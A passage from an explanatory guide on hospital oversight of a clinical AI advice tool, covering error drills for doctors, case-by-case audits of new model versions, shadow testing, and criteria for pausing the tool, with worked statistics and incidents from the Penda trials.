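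In a drill, the choice of cases matters as much as the mistakes. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the doctor would have solved better alone, so a drill should use cases that most staff get right unaided. Like the practice cases in training, it should also include some that only the AI gets right, or doctors will learn to reject all surprising advice.

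If twenty doctors each see five pieces of wrong advice, the 100 results are enough to estimate how often the department's doctors are misled, to within about ten percentage points. Managers should leave individual scores out of performance reviews, or people will try to work out which cases are drills instead of looking for errors.

### Audit every new version

Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results apply to one version of the model. Korom and colleagues present AI Consult's ability to run on almost any language model as an advantage, and it is one for a clinic that wants to upgrade. But it also means someone can replace the model the clinic audited without changing anything on the doctor's screen.

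An update can help on average and still cause trouble. Suppose the old version is wrong on 75 of 1,000 test cases and the new one on 60. The new version may have fixed 40 errors and made 25 new ones. Those 25 are on cases where doctors had good reason to trust the AI, so they are the ones most likely to mislead. The hospital should therefore compare the versions case by case:

1. Treat any change to the model, its instructions, its alert thresholds or the data it receives as a new version. The contract should require the vendor to announce such changes in advance.
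2. Run both versions on the test cases from the paired audit, several times each, and read every case that the new version gets wrong and the old one got right.
3. Run the new version in shadow mode on current patients for a few weeks, since old cases may not include this winter's infections or a new form.
4. Recalculate how often the AI is right when it and the doctor disagree, and update the deference rule and the training cases.
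5. Replace some test cases every year with recent ones.

If the vendor won't keep a version fixed, the hospital can run a smaller set of cases every week and look for sudden changes.

### When to pause the tool

During the trial, an independent safety board reviewed the results on a schedule, starting after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend stopping. The researchers had to report serious events to it within 48 hours. Few hospitals will set up a board for a piece of software, but each can name one person who has the authority to switch it off and doesn't answer to whoever bought it. That person should pause the tool, at least for the affected type of case, if any of these happen:

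- A review finds that the AI's advice contributed to a death or severe injury.
- Induced errors outnumber corrected ones.
- The vendor changes the model without notice, or the test cases show a sudden drop.
- Staff begin to accept nearly everything within seconds, and a drill confirms that they no longer catch errors.
- Alerts arrive late, go to the wrong people or don't appear.

The last problem is easy to overlook because it concerns how the advice is delivered rather than its quality. Early in the first Penda study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that time the alerts didn't reliably appear on the screen, and Korom and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinician saw them. During the later trial, a configuration error gave the tool to some officers who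 weren't supposed to have it. A daily automatic test with an invented patient would catch many such faults.

The second sign is reliable only with enough cases. Suppose errors are corrected and induced at the hypothetical hospital's ratio of 40 to 15. Among 55 corrected or induced errors, the chance that induced ones would equal or outnumber corrected ones is below one in 1,000, so that result would be a strong reason to stop. Among only 20, the chance is about 3%, so the same result would justify looking more closely before stopping.

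Pausing the tool prevents the errors it induces, but the hospital also loses its corrections. Staff should know in advance how they will work without it, and whether a colleague will review the types of case in which it corrected the most errors.
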